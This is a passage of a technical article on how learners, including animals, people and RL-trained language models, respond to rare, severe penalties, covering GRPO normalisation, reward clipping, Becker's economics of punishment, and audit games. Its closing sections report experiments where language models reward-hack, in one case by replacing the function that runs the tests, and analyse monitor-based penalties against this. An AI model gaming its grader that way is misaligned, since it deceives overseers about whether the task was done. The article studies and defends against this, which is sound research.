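People who learn from experience also tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between two gambles. Half read the amounts and probabilities. The other half could press two unmarked buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one choice for real money.

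One problem offered students a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average, at −3.2. Among students who read a description of the gamble, 36 per cent took it, compared with 72 per cent of those who had sampled it. The typical student drew only 15 samples, about seven from each option, and a 10 per cent event has a 48 per cent chance of not appearing in seven draws. Across the six problems, 78 per cent of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

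Memory seems to have added to the effect. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75 per cent of the final choices, while the first half predicted only 59 per cent. This is roughly what one would expect from an agent with a high learning rate α.

Critics replied that small samples alone could explain the result, without any tendency to underweight rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. An experiment described by Erev (2024), in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, also supports this view. Participants chose 25 times between a certain loss of 1 and a one in 20 chance of losing 20, and they knew these odds from the start. At first 51 per cent chose the certain loss. After five rounds in which they saw the results of both options,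 65 per cent chose the gamble. Because participants saw both results whichever option they chose, avoiding the gamble could not have hidden its outcomes from them.

A constant learning rate does not fit all of this evidence, because it predicts that people avoid a gamble most strongly right after a loss and then gradually return to it. Erev reports that, after a rare and extreme outcome, the tendency to respond to it is weakest three rounds later and strongest 11 to 16 rounds later. He explains this by supposing that people look for past situations with a similar sequence of recent outcomes. A sequence that includes a rare loss has few precedents, so people rely on a very small sample while the loss is recent.

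### An experiment with rats

Rats did nearly the opposite in an experiment reported in *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events* (Degoulet, Willem and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026). Twenty rats could poke their noses into any of four holes, and each poke brought either sugar pellets or a time-out during which they could earn nothing. At two holes, time-outs usually lasted 3 or 9 seconds, sometimes 36, and rarely 240. At the other two, they usually lasted 6 or 12 seconds and never more than 15. The extreme outcomes made up less than 0.5% of events.

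Over 41 sessions of 20 minutes, 13 of the 20 rats almost completely avoided the holes with the 240-second time-out. Excluding the 240-second time-outs, the average time-out was 8.7 seconds at those holes and 9.3 seconds at the others. Avoiding them therefore shortens the average time-out only if more than about one in 380 of their time-outs lasts 240 seconds. The same 13 rats were much less consistent about rare gains. They only sometimes sought out the two holes that occasionally gave 80 pellets.

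Degoulet and colleagues then fitted learning models to each rat's choices. Standard Q-learning failed for almost all of them. For 17 rats, the best model gave a separate, fixed weight to holes that could produce extreme outcomes. In 11 of the 13 cautious rats, the extreme time-outs seemed to affect choices only through that weight, and not through the running average. This resembles intrinsic fear, which also keeps the memory of danger separate from the value estimate. The separation would keep the effect of a time-out from fading as quickly as it does in an estimate with α = 0.1.

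These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Before the test, the experimenters assigned each rat's two favourite holes to the options without the long time-out, so a rat that kept its old habits would have looked cautious. Degoulet and colleagues reply that most rats varied their choices, but a rat could vary its choices and still mostly use its two favourites. The journal *eLife* rated the evidence "incomplete", partly because the design makes it hard to separate a response to extreme events from a general dislike of risk. Degoulet and colleagues also take the rats' steady participation as evidence against a strong hot stove effect. But a rat could keep participating while avoiding two particular holes after a few bad experiences, which is what the effect predicts.

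### Why the findings differ

Students and rats most likely differed because the rats had all experienced the rare punishment. By the end of training, every rat had experienced the extreme time-out at least four times, because for several sessions the experimenters had left open only the holes that could produce it. Many students never saw the rare loss, and those who saw it as often as expected were far less willing to gamble.

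Exposure cannot be the whole explanation, because the participants in Erev's experiment knew the odds and still came to prefer the gamble. The size of the punishment may matter too. The students' rare loss was about ten times the certain one, while the rats' longest time-out was 80 times their shortest and took up a fifth of a session. The rats also lost little time by being cautious, about 0.6 seconds per time-out, and their favourite holes were on the cautious side. Degoulet and colleagues report that preliminary tests with people, in a version without the moderately rare outcomes, produced the same patterns as in the rats. If that holds up, the difference is due more to the design of the task than to the species.

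## Policy gradients, clipping and normalisation

Policy-gradient methods can learn a policy without first estimating what each action is worth. They sample actions and make each one more or less likely, depending on the reward that followed. Most reinforcement learning of language models now works this way. Many of these methods clip or rescale rewards, which can remove information about a penalty's size from the data even when the punishment occurs.

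### The policy-gradient update

Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a network, and π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to action a. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the agent changes θ by

η(r − b) ∇log π(a).

The gradient ∇log π(a) is the direction in which a change of θ raises log π(a) fastest, and the learning rate η scales the step. The baseline b is usually an estimate of the average reward under the current policy. The difference r − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action did than the baseline. The update makes the action more likely if this estimate is positive and less likely if it is negative. Averaged over many samples, the update points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

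In the two-action example, θ can be a single number, the log-odds of the risky action. If q is the probability of that action, ∇log π is 1 − q for the risky action and −q for the safe one. Suppose the agent chooses each action half the time and uses no baseline. Then θ changes by +0.5η after an unpunished risky action, by −999.5η after a punished one, and not at all after a safe one. The average change is −0.25η per episode, which correctly makes the risky action less likely, but the standard deviation is about 22η, or 90 times the size of the average.

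A baseline often removes much of this noise. If every reward were 1,000 higher, an agent without a baseline would strongly reinforce whatever it had just done, and subtracting 1,000 would prevent this. In the running example, a baseline hardly helps. Subtracting the policy's average reward of −0.5 leaves the standard deviation at about 22η, because a baseline cannot remove variation that comes from chance after the agent has chosen.

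One punishment can also stop the agent from learning more about an action. With η = 0.01, a punishment lowers the log-odds of the risky action by 10, which takes its probability from 50 per cent to about 0.005 per cent. The agent then tries it about once in 22,000 episodes, which is another form of the hot stove effect. If the agent already takes the risky action 99 per cent of the time, the same punishment lowers that probability only to 98.8 per cent, because 1 − q is then only 0.01.

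### Signal and noise in the gradient

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much can be learned about a rare event from one sample. The result applies to a reward that is non-zero only when an event of probability ε occurs, such as a correct answer to a very hard question. For any direction in which θ could change, Z is the part of one sampled update, reward times gradient, that lies in that direction. The paper defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the absolute value of the average of Z divided by the square root of the average of Z².

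Let M₁ be the average of Z when the event occurs, and M₂ the average of Z² when it occurs. At all other times Z is 0, so the overall averages are εM₁ and εM₂, and

signal-to-noise ratio = √ε × |M₁| / √M₂ ≤ √ε.

The inequality holds because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Multiplying every reward by 2,000 scales the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so a larger reward or penalty does not improve the ratio.

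The lemma applies to the penalty part of the risky action's reward, which is −2,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0. The penalty's signal-to-noise ratio per try is at most √0.001, or about 0.03. The lemma does not cover the +1 that comes with every try. Including it lowers the ratio to about 0.016, because the +1 cancels half of the average penalty but does not reduce the noise.

Averaging over N samples multiplies the ratio by √N, so the penalty's part of the gradient reaches a ratio of 1 after about 1,000 tries. Song and colleagues conclude that finding the sign of the gradient with failure probability δ takes on the order of (1/ε) log(1/δ) samples, which has the same form as the number of tries needed to meet the punishment at least once. Estimating the whole gradient with a standard error of half its size takes 16,000 tries of the risky action, the same number as estimating the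 value, so learning the policy directly saves no data here.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the policy-gradient method behind much current training of reasoning models. It takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of G answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A grader, usually a program, gives each answer a reward.
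3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. It uses the resulting advantage for every token, or piece of text, in that answer.

The advantage of answer i is therefore

A = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0 and the group gives no reward-based update. (Many versions also include a term that pulls the policy back towards an earlier model, and only this term then has any effect.)

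A model that writes programs might always take a risky action, such as a shortcut that saves time but deletes a database once in 1,000 runs. Each answer earns +1, or −1,999 if it deletes the database. A group of 16 answers contains at least one punishment with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, which is about 1.6 per cent, or one group in 63. In the other 62 groups, every answer earns +1, so there is no update.

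Even the punished group does not teach this model to avoid the shortcut, because all 16 answers in the group used it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the advantages within a group always sum to zero. The update makes the punished answer less likely and the other 15 more likely, so its effects on the probability of the shortcut cancel, and the model learns only from accidental differences in wording. To learn to avoid the shortcut, the model needs groups that also contain answers without it.

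### The advantage of one punished answer

Suppose that G − 1 answers earn the same reward and one earns L less. The group's mean is then L/G below the common reward. The punished answer lies L(G − 1)/G below the mean, and each of the others lies L/G above it. The variance is

[L²(G − 1)²/G² + (G − 1)L²/G²] / G = L²(G − 1)/G²,

so the standard deviation is L√(G − 1)/G. Dividing by it cancels L, and the punished answer gets an advantage of

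−√(G − 1).

In a group of 16 answers, the one punished answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the other 15 gets +0.26. Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the variance, which changes −3.87 to −3.75. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) covers the opposite case, a rare correct answer, whose advantage is √((1 − p)/p) when a fraction p of answers is correct. If only one of the G answers is correct, p = 1/G and the advantage is √(G − 1).

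The following table uses the same actions as before, each with an expected reward of −1. The last two columns are for a group of 16 answers in which one is punished and the others earn +1.

| Probability p | Penalty L | Groups of 16 with a punishment | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 81% | −3.87 | −18.75 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 1.6% | −3.87 | −1,875 |
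| 0.00001 | 200,000 | 0.016% | −3.87 | −187,500 |

A larger penalty therefore cannot make up for its rarity. If a rare penalty becomes ten times rarer and ten times larger, the expected reward stays the same, but the penalty's influence on the policy falls to about a tenth. (Whether designers can trade frequency against severity in general is a wider question.)

In practice the other answers also differ. Suppose each answer also earns a quality score, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within the group. Without a punishment, an answer 0.3 above the average gets an advantage of +1, and one 0.3 below it gets −1. A punishment of 2,000 raises the group's standard deviation to about 484, and the same two answers get +0.259 and +0.258, so the update reinforces good and bad answers almost equally. In the same group, a punishment of only 2 would give the punished answer an advantage of about −3.3,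 and a punishment of 20 would give it −3.87, almost the same as a punishment of 2,000.

### When division reverses the choice

If the model uses the shortcut in half its answers, a typical group contains eight risky answers and eight safe ones. Because the advantages sum to zero, the change in the log-odds of the risky action is proportional to the sum of the risky answers' advantages. A positive sum makes the risky action more likely.

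| Eight risky and eight safe answers | Share of groups | Sum with division | Sum without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer punished | 99.2% | +8 | +4 |
| One answer punished | 0.8% | −2.1 | −996 |
| Average over all groups | 100% | +7.9 | −4 |

When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it moves the policy towards the risky action on average, and more data makes this more certain. This holds for any mix of the two actions. Even with an arbitrarily large penalty, the average would turn against the risky action in these groups only if the punishment followed at least about 16 per cent of risky answers.

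This happens because the divisor depends on whether the group contains a punishment. It enlarges small differences in ordinary groups and shrinks the large difference in the punished one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two answers, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. GRPO then favours the action that wins more often, which is the risky one.

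Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this kind of bias when they trained models to predict the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. In a simulation with 20 categories of event, GRPO pushed predictions to 99 per cent, the highest available value, when the true probability was above one half, and to 1 per cent, the lowest, when it was below. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.239, and it fell to 0.002 without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

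In a repeat of the test with a four-billion-parameter language model that predicted the results of gene experiments, the gap fell from 0.292 to 0.036. The proposed explanation resembles the one for the shortcut. When the outcome contradicts a confident prediction, the rewards in that group are widely spread, so the division weakens the penalty for overconfidence.

Bereket and Leskovec also tested PPO, which learns its baseline with a separate network, and a method that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. Neither divided by the group's standard deviation, and both gave well-calibrated predictions. *AlphaBet* (2026), a method for training forecasting agents, omits the division for the same reason. It adds that the distortion can make a forecast overconfident, flatten it or shift it towards another outcome.

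Without the division, the expected update is (G − 1)/G times the correct policy gradient, so it favours the safe action. But almost all the evidence then comes from a few very large updates. In groups of eight risky and eight safe answers, the sum has an average of −4 and a standard deviation of about 89. Reducing the standard error to 2 takes about 2,000 groups, containing 16,000 risky answers.

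The size of these updates depends on the scale of the rewards, so results from tasks with right and wrong answers can be misleading. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, with rewards of 0 and 1, leaving out the division by the standard deviation makes the advantages nearly three times smaller when one answer in a group of eight differs from the rest. When one answer in a group of 16 receives a penalty of 2,000 and the rest receive 0, leaving out the division makes the advantages 484 times larger.

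### Clipping and rescaling

Designers have long limited large rewards because neural networks learn badly from them. A network's outputs depend on its weights in a highly non-linear way, so one very large update can make its other outputs wrong too. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) show that doubling the values a network has to learn quadruples the updates to its lower layers, provided the top layer has already grown to match the larger values. At a first punishment it has not, so a penalty 2,000 times the usual reward makes the update about 2,000 times larger, not four million times.

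Experiments confirm that the size of rewards matters. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent was trained on 57 Atari games at once. Without reward clipping, the standard agents learned nothing on at least half of the games. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), multiplying every reward by 1,000 reduced an actor-critic agent's score on Catch, a simple game, from 0.993 to 0.002. Both experiments made rewards large throughout, so they are only indirect evidence about a penalty that is large and rare.

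Reward clipping is the oldest and crudest remedy. The original deep Q-network clipped every reward to between −1 and +1 so that the same training parameters would work across many Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, but the agent received only +1. It therefore learned to maximise how often it was rewarded instead of its total score. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that clipping raised mean scores on Atari, and attributes this to the way many of the games award points.

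In the running example, reward clipping turns −1,999 into −1. The risky action's expected reward becomes 0.999 − 0.001 = +0.998, so the agent prefers it to the safe action. The standard error is 0.01 after only 40 tries, but the agent is estimating the mean of the clipped rewards rather than the true rewards. Clipping the error r − V in the value update has almost the same effect. The estimate settles at about +0.999, where the small upward steps balance the rare downward step, whose size is fixed by the clipping.

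**Gradient clipping** limits the whole update instead of the reward. If the gradient is longer than a set limit, the algorithm shortens it to that limit without changing its direction. The result depends on how many samples the algorithm averages first. With batches of 256 episodes, half of them risky, and a limit of 1, a batch without a punishment changes θ by +0.25η. One punishment would make the change −3.66η, but clipping limits it to −η. About 12 per cent of batches contain a punishment, so the average update is about +0.10η, which favours the risky action. With batches of 16,000 episodes, the average gradient rarely reaches the limit and the update keeps its correct sign. A real gradient has many components, and clipping scales them all down, so the model also learns less from the ordinary episodes in a batch that contains a punishment.

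PPO and GRPO use another kind of clipping when they make several updates from the same batch. They stop changing an answer's probability once it has moved past a limit, often 20 per cent. This has no effect on the first update, so a large penalty still counts in full in that update. Bereket and Leskovec found that this clipping caused no bias, even with a much stricter limit, but their rewards never fell below about −4.6.

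**Adaptive rescaling** keeps the size of a penalty under some conditions. Van Hasselt and colleagues' method, Pop-Art, tracks a running mean and standard deviation of the values that the network has to predict. The network learns from the rescaled values, and its last layer adjusts so that a change of scale does not alter existing predictions. If β is the weight of the newest value in the running averages, no rescaled value can exceed

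√((1 − β)/β)

in size. With β = 0.0001 the limit is about 100. This is the same formula as GRPO's √(G − 1), with β in place of 1/G.

After a long series of +1 rewards, a first punishment therefore becomes about −100 after normalisation, whether its original size was 2,000 or 20,000. But Pop-Art also records the scale, which is ten times larger in the second case, and multiplies the network's output by it, so the value estimate still reflects the size of the penalty. With rewards multiplied by 1,000 in the Catch experiment, Pop-Art restored the score to 0.996.

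When Pop-Art rescales the advantages in a policy-gradient method, the effect depends on the length of its memory, which β sets. With β = 0.0001, the memory covers about 10,000 tries and usually includes several punishments. The running standard deviation therefore stays fairly close to 63, and dividing by a nearly constant number does not change which action looks better. With β = 0.01, the limit on the size of a rescaled value falls to about 10, which protects the network better. But the standard deviation then shrinks between punishments, so dividing by it enlarges the ordinary gains and recreates GRPO's bias towards the risky action.

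### Groups without signal

If each answer earns one of two rewards, and one of them has probability p, a group of G answers gives no update with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

*DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to decide which problems are too easy or too hard to learn from. Groups with identical rewards are common even in ordinary training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that, on mathematics problems with eight answers per group, 59 per cent of 16,882 training steps produced such groups, rising from 54 per cent early in training to 62 per cent late. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a peak of 85 per cent. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that, with 16 answers per group, nearly 45 per cent of groups were entirely wrong at first and about 35 per cent at the end. The example of the model that always uses the shortcut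 is more extreme, at 98.4 per cent.

Safety training has a similar problem. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the model learned nothing from GRPO on 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. The proposed explanation is that a model often refuses a harmful request in all eight samples, so all eight earn the same reward and the group provides no learning signal. The experimenters did not report how many groups had identical rewards, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

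Most proposed fixes are for rare correct answers. The formula is the same for rare punishments, but the learning problem differs in two ways. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is correct every time, so one success identifies something worth repeating, whereas one unpunished use of the shortcut does not show that the shortcut is safe. Successes also become more frequent as the model learns to repeat them, which strengthens the signal, while punishments become rarer as the model learns to avoid them, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio.

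The simplest fix is to sample more. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a method called DAPO, which discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and samples new ones. This works for punishments too, but at p = 0.001 it takes about 63 groups, or 1,000 risky answers, to find one punishment. Larger groups don't reduce the number of answers needed. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* that larger groups raise the chance of seeing a rare outcome without making it less rare.

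Some fixes to GRPO would make rare punishments harder to learn from. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) allocates more samples where rewards vary most, because GRPO's signal is strongest there. If 16 uses of the shortcut have all gone unpunished, the observed variance is 0, and a rule based on it would send further samples elsewhere. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to groups in which most answers are correct, so that common solutions do not crowd out rare ones. This raised the share of mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent. But if an unpunished answer counts as correct, a group with one punishment in 16 has a success rate of 15/16, and the basic form of the rule would shrink the punished answer's advantage from −3.87 to −0.24.

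In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that more than 35 per cent of prompts gave no signal in their training runs. Among other changes, they replaced the observed success rate with a Bayesian estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, the estimated success rate is 0.1 and all eight get a negative advantage, which is reasonable. If all eight go unpunished, the estimate is 0.9 and all eight get a positive advantage, including any that took the risky action. The whole method reduced training computation by about 48 per cent without lowering accuracy on mathematics.

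Another approach is to make the rare outcome more frequent. Beliaev gives the model the first part of a correct solution and adjusts how much it gives so that about half the attempts succeed. With the same training computation, this more than doubled a small model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems compared with ordinary GRPO. The equivalent for punishments is to start episodes shortly before an accident. This can work if earlier steps lead to the accident, but not if the accident is pure chance, as in the running example. It also makes accidents more common in training than in use, so the agent will overestimate the risk unless it corrects for the difference.

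Luo and colleagues instead store earlier correct answers and reuse them when a new group contains none. A store of punished answers would resemble the danger buffer in intrinsic fear, but the model would learn less from it than from stored correct answers. A correct answer shows the model what to do, while making a punished answer less likely spreads its probability over all the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were, regardless of whether they are safe. Song and colleagues' own remedy is written feedback that explains what went wrong.

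*RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising bad actions that the model samples often, because these penalties make rewards differ within a group even when every answer has the same final result. In the programming example, a designer could use a program to detect the shortcut and penalise every use of it, whether or not a database is deleted.

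## Whether severe, infrequent punishment can replace mild, frequent punishment

Penalising every use of a forbidden shortcut requires checking every answer, which is expensive if the check needs a human reviewer or a large model. A designer might instead deliberately make the punishment rare but severe, checking only a few answers and raising the penalty to make up for the violations that go unnoticed.

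### Becker's argument for rare checks

The case for doing this comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, looks for the level of policing and punishment that costs society least. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, describes it as one of the first works to apply economics to crime and law enforcement. The argument for rare and severe punishment runs as follows:

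1. Catching offenders is costly, and catching a larger share of them costs more. In 1965, American police and courts spent about $2,000 per arrest on seven major felonies.
2. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time in other ways.
3. For people who are indifferent to risk, the deterrent is the expected penalty pL, where p is the probability of conviction and L is the penalty.
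4. Lowering p and raising L in proportion keeps pL the same. The number of offences and the total cost of punishing people do not change, but the cost of catching them falls.

The cheapest policy is therefore to bring p close to zero and make L very large. Becker suggests that this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of conviction.

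The argument fails for a trial-and-error learner because it doesn't know the odds. Becker says his approach does not assume "perfect knowledge", and offenders need not know p exactly. But if p is divided by 100 and L is multiplied by 100, their behaviour stays the same only if their beliefs change to match. A reinforcement-learning agent must estimate the expected penalty from the punishments it receives, and the accuracy of its estimate depends on p and L separately.

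### Two schemes with the same expected penalty

Suppose the risky action breaks a rule and gives the agent a reward of 1. An inspector checks random episodes and recognises every violation in them. Under frequent checking, the inspector checks one episode in ten and the penalty for a violation is 20, while under rare checking these figures are one in 1,000 and 2,000. The expected penalty is 2 in both cases, so a violation has an expected value of −1, compared with 0 for complying.

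| | Frequent checks | Rare checks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of punishment | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Penalty | 20 | 2,000 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 6 | 63 |
| Violations for a standard error of 0.5 | 144 | 16,000 |
| Expected punishments in those violations | 14 | 16 |
| Runs in which violating looks profitable after 144 violations | 2% | 87% |

With rare checking, the agent needs 111 times as many violations but almost the same number of punishments to form an equally accurate estimate, because accuracy depends mainly on how many punishments it has received.

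The inspector also has to check episodes in which the agent complied. If the agent breaks the rule in half its episodes, frequent checking takes about 29 checks over 288 episodes, and rare checking takes about 32 checks over 32,000 episodes. Rare checking therefore saves no checks while the agent is learning what a violation is worth.

Rare, severe punishment can still be a reasonable choice if the agent needs that many episodes anyway. Suppose that learning the main task takes a million episodes, and the agent breaks the rule in a tenth of them. Frequent checking would take 100,000 checks. Rare checking would take 1,000 and still produce about 100 punishments, enough to estimate the value of a violation with a standard error of 0.2. This is a reasonable trade if the episodes are simulations that take little compute and violations in them do no harm. It is a poor choice if each episode is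 a day's work on a real computer system, or if the agent has so few opportunities to break the rule that it does so only 100 times in the whole run. With only 100 violations, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of never being punished.

A designer could also start with frequent checks and make them rarer, raising the penalty in proportion. The expected value of a violation stays at −1, so an agent that has already learned this value has nothing new to learn. With a constant learning rate, however, the agent's estimate can still drift back above 0 between punishments. At a learning rate of 0.001, this would take about 69,000 decisions if the agent breaks the rule in 1 per cent of them.

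All of this assumes that the training method preserves the size of the penalty, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not.

### Agents that know the odds or dislike risk

An agent that knows p and L can work out the value of a violation without any samples and comply from the start. People are closer to this case, since they read laws and hear about other people's convictions, and one well-publicised trial can inform thousands. (The later section on learning about a punishment before it occurs covers telling a model the rule.) But knowledge may not be enough if the agent keeps learning from its own rewards. In the experiment Erev describes, people knew the odds of a rare loss and still came to prefer the gamble after a few rounds of feedback.

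Risk aversion can make a rare, large penalty a stronger deterrent, but only after the learner has been punished at least once. Becker argues that if offenders dislike risk, making punishment rarer and proportionally larger reduces crime as well as saving money. The CVaR of a violation, which is its average value over the worst 5 per cent of cases, is −19 under frequent checking and −39 under rare checking, so rare checking should deter a risk-averse agent more once it has learned these values. But under rare checking, most agents have not been punished even once after 144 violations.

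Becker doubted that real offenders dislike risk. Studies of seven felonies in American states usually found that crime responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and people with judicial experience commonly agreed. In Becker's model, this means that offenders prefer risk, at least in the range of punishments observed. The cheapest policy then usually combines a moderate probability with a moderate penalty, so Becker did not conclude that punishment should generally be rare and severe.

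However, learners who are indifferent to risk could produce the same pattern. Suppose that many agents each break the rule 1,000 times under rare checking, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of punishment each time. About 37 per cent are never punished, so breaking the rule looks profitable to them. Doubling the penalty doesn't change that share, because agents who have never been punished can't respond to the penalty's size. Doubling the probability of punishment cuts the share to 14 per cent. If offenders learn the odds mainly from experience, a stronger response to probability than to severity is therefore weak evidence of a taste for risk.

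### Charging the expected penalty every time

If a program can easily detect every violation, the designer has no reason to leave the penalty to chance and can subtract 2 from the reward each time. Every violation then earns −1, with zero variance, so the agent can learn its value from a single try. GRPO's division also does no harm here, because in any group that contains both kinds of answer, every violation scores below every compliant answer.

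Becker reaches the same result for people. If catching and convicting offenders cost nothing, he would set the probability of conviction at 1 and the fine equal to the harm done. His case for rare punishment depends on checks being expensive, and in much of machine learning a check takes only a few more lines of code.

The detector does not have to be perfect. If it finds a random half of the violations, a penalty of 4 for each violation it finds keeps the expected penalty at 2 per violation. The standard deviation is then 2 instead of 63, and 16 violations are enough to estimate the expected penalty with a standard error of 0.5.

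A designer who invented the lottery knows p and L, so charging the expected penalty is easy. It is harder when the danger is real, as with the shortcut that deletes a database once in 1,000 runs, because someone has to estimate the probability from other evidence, such as accident records. The estimate can be rough. Any charge above 1 makes the shortcut unprofitable, so any estimate above 0.0005 leads to the right choice.

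A flat penalty can also hide differences in risk between situations. Suppose the shortcut is dangerous in only a tenth of the situations where the agent uses it, and in those it deletes a database once in 100 runs. The average risk is still one in 1,000, but a penalty of 2 on every use would deter the agent from the harmless nine tenths of uses, each worth +1, as well as the dangerous tenth. The agent would eventually learn to tell these situations apart if it were punished only for actual deletions. It can't learn this from a flat penalty, so the designer has to set different penalties for the two kinds of situation.

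### When the inspector is also a learner

So far the designer has fixed the rate of checking, but *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's model to two language models that both learn. A solver answers questions, and an auditor looks at every answer and decides which to challenge. Only a challenge triggers the resource-intensive procedure that settles whether the answer was bad. The companion post, *alignment as equilibrium design* (May 2026), bases the analogy on the effect of training, which reinforces some behaviours and discourages others whether or not the model deliberates about rewards.

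In the basic model, the solver gains Ω from a bad answer and loses D if an audit exposes it. If a is the probability of an audit, good answers pay better when

aD > Ω,

which is Becker's comparison of expected penalty and gain. The auditor earns R for exposing a bad answer, pays K for each audit and pays a further F for challenging a good answer. If a share s of answers is good, an audit is worthwhile when

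(1 − s)R − sF > K.

When the penalty could deter the solver and a catch is worth more than an audit costs, neither side can settle on always doing the same thing. If the solver always behaves, the auditor has nothing to catch and stops auditing, and bad answers become profitable again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which both sides are indifferent:

a = Ω/D and s = (R − K)/(R + F).

A larger penalty D therefore lowers the audit rate in equilibrium but leaves the share of good answers unchanged. Suppose the solver gains 1 from a bad answer. The auditor then checks 5 per cent of answers if the penalty is 20, and 0.05 per cent if it is 2,000. If the auditor gains 10 per catch, loses 1 per audit and loses nothing extra for a false alarm, 90 per cent of answers are good in both cases. The solver will behave better only if the auditor's rewards change.

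This is a serious problem for severe penalties because it pushes the system towards rare, severe punishment, which is the hardest kind for a trial-and-error learner to learn from. At the two equilibrium audit rates, estimating the expected penalty with a standard error of 0.5 takes 76 bad answers when the penalty is 20 and about 8,000 when it is 2,000. But this result depends on the auditor choosing how often to audit in response to its own rewards. A designer who selects answers for audit with a random-number generator can raise the penalty without reducing the number of audits. Becker saw a related danger in human courts, where juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very harsh.

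Agarwal and colleagues also find that the mixed equilibrium is not stable in general, so training may never settle there. To address this, they use a controller that changes both models' rewards during training. They tested it on programming problems with a seven-billion-parameter model. The solver wrote code or abstained, and the auditor could write one test meant to expose a bug. After each of 80 rounds, the controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had led to good results.

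The share of samples with an incorrect program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent. With fixed rewards it ended at about 60 per cent, and training the solver alone left it at 62 per cent. On a separate set of 400 problems, the model trained with the controller gave incorrect programs for 57 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a model trained with one of the fixed schemes. But the controller-trained model abstained much more often and solved fewer problems.

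Each method had only one training run, and the controller changed whole sets of rewards at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a larger penalty on auditing. It also does not test rare checks, because reference tests determined whether each program was correct.

### Penalties from an imperfect monitor

Several experiments have penalised models for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) imposed a flat penalty whenever it detected a hack during training. Larger penalties reduced hacking on two other sets of programming problems, from 38 to 15 per cent on one and from 14 to 3 per cent on the other. More severe penalties can therefore reduce hacking when detection is reliable.

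In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied less reliable detection. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO on programming problems, using groups of 16 answers and ten training runs per condition. An answer earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests. A flaw in the setup let the model replace the function that ran the tests with its own version, and without a monitor it learned to do so in every run.

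They first simulated monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping some at random. With a monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time and a penalty of 3, a hack has an expected reward of

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

About 35 per cent of honest attempts succeeded, and the monitor wrongly penalised a tenth of all honest attempts, so an honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average, more than hacking did. But GRPO compares answers to the same problem, and on a problem that the model cannot solve, an honest attempt earns an average of only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is less than hacking earns.

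Whether a larger penalty can fix this depends on how well the monitor separates hacks from honest answers. If it flags a fraction d of hacks and a fraction f of honest answers, and hacking gains g, then honesty pays better when

L(d − f) > g.

On an unsolvable problem g is 3, so the penalty must exceed 3.75 with the 90 per cent monitor and 7.5 with a 70 per cent monitor. If the monitor is right only half the time, d and f are equal and no penalty is large enough. A larger penalty also further reduces the reward for honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake.

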